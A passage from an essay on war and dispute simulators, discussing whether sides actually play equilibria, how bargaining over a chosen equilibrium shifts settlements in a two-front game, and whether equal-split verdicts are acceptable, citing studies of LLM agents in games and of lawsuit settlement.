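A simulator that reports equilibria also assumes that the sides would play one. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents played a game about sharing a network's resources and another about how much rival firms produce. They tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the context didn't make the game zero-sum. These results depend on the prompts and the models. Two armies run by such agents might both have held back in the escalation game and kept 50 each, an outcome that a simulator would miss if it reported only the equilibria of a single round.

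### An equilibrium chosen by treaty

When the range is too wide, the sides can pick one equilibrium and have the simulator work out what follows from it. But each equilibrium favours somebody, so the sides have to bargain over the choice. The result depends on what each would get if the bargaining failed, which is what they wanted the simulator to predict.

In the version of the two-front game with an extra loss of 70, the settlement can depend heavily on which equilibrium the sides take as their starting point. Suppose they agree to share equally whatever they save by not fighting, and the ordinary loss from war is 10 each. If they start from the equilibrium in which the attacker strikes an unguarded South, war is worth 50 to the attacker and 30 to the defender, so they save 20 and the attacker gets 60. If they start from the one in which it strikes an unguarded North, the attacker gets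 90. If they start from the mixed equilibrium, which is worth about 4 to the attacker and nothing to the defender, the attacker gets about 52. The attacker would argue for starting from the unguarded North and the defender for the mixed equilibrium, and a more accurate simulator couldn't settle the disagreement.

### Does the number have to be right?

One response is that the verdict only has to be acceptable, so it matters little which division within the tolerance the simulator picks. Balzer and Schneider's analysis of lawsuits offers some support. An equal split that ignores the parties' strength settles every case if no strong party expects more than half from a hearing. When evidence costs a weak party three times as much as a strong one, this holds as long as at least a quarter of parties are strong, because a strong party then meets another strong one often enough to lower what it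 expects from a hearing. They also cite a report from the federal court in Northern California, where 88 percent of participants in such procedures said the benefits outweighed the cost and more than 90 percent thought them fair, although only about 60 percent of cases settled.

The opposing view is that a number with no basis in the conflict only postpones the dispute. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, both would accept an equal split only when the attacker's chance of winning is between 0.40 and 0.60. A weak country with a 5 percent chance would gladly accept half, but its neighbour would get 85 by fighting and would refuse. If the neighbour had committed to equal splits, the weak country could profit by starting disputes over any territory it wanted. *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014) lists related problems in workplace disputes: third-party settlements may be extreme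 and less acceptable than voluntary ones, common procedures lead to more disputes than strikes and lockouts do, and people can come to rely increasingly on these procedures.

The second view is right about conflicts where the odds are well defined. The verdict then has to match the odds to within the tolerance, and the sides can't know that an equal split is acceptable without a rough idea of them. But when the range of equilibrium outcomes is wider than the tolerance, the simulator has no single set of odds to match. The only remaining test is whether both sides accept the rule for choosing among those outcomes, and they are more likely to accept one before they know whom it favours. Balzer and Schneider point out that parties who don't yet know their own strength would always agree to share equally. In the example where 20 percent of parties are strong, a party that doesn't know its strength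 expects only about 11 percent of the disputed sum from a hearing, so half is a very good offer. Once it learns that it is strong, it expects 53 percent and turns the same offer down.
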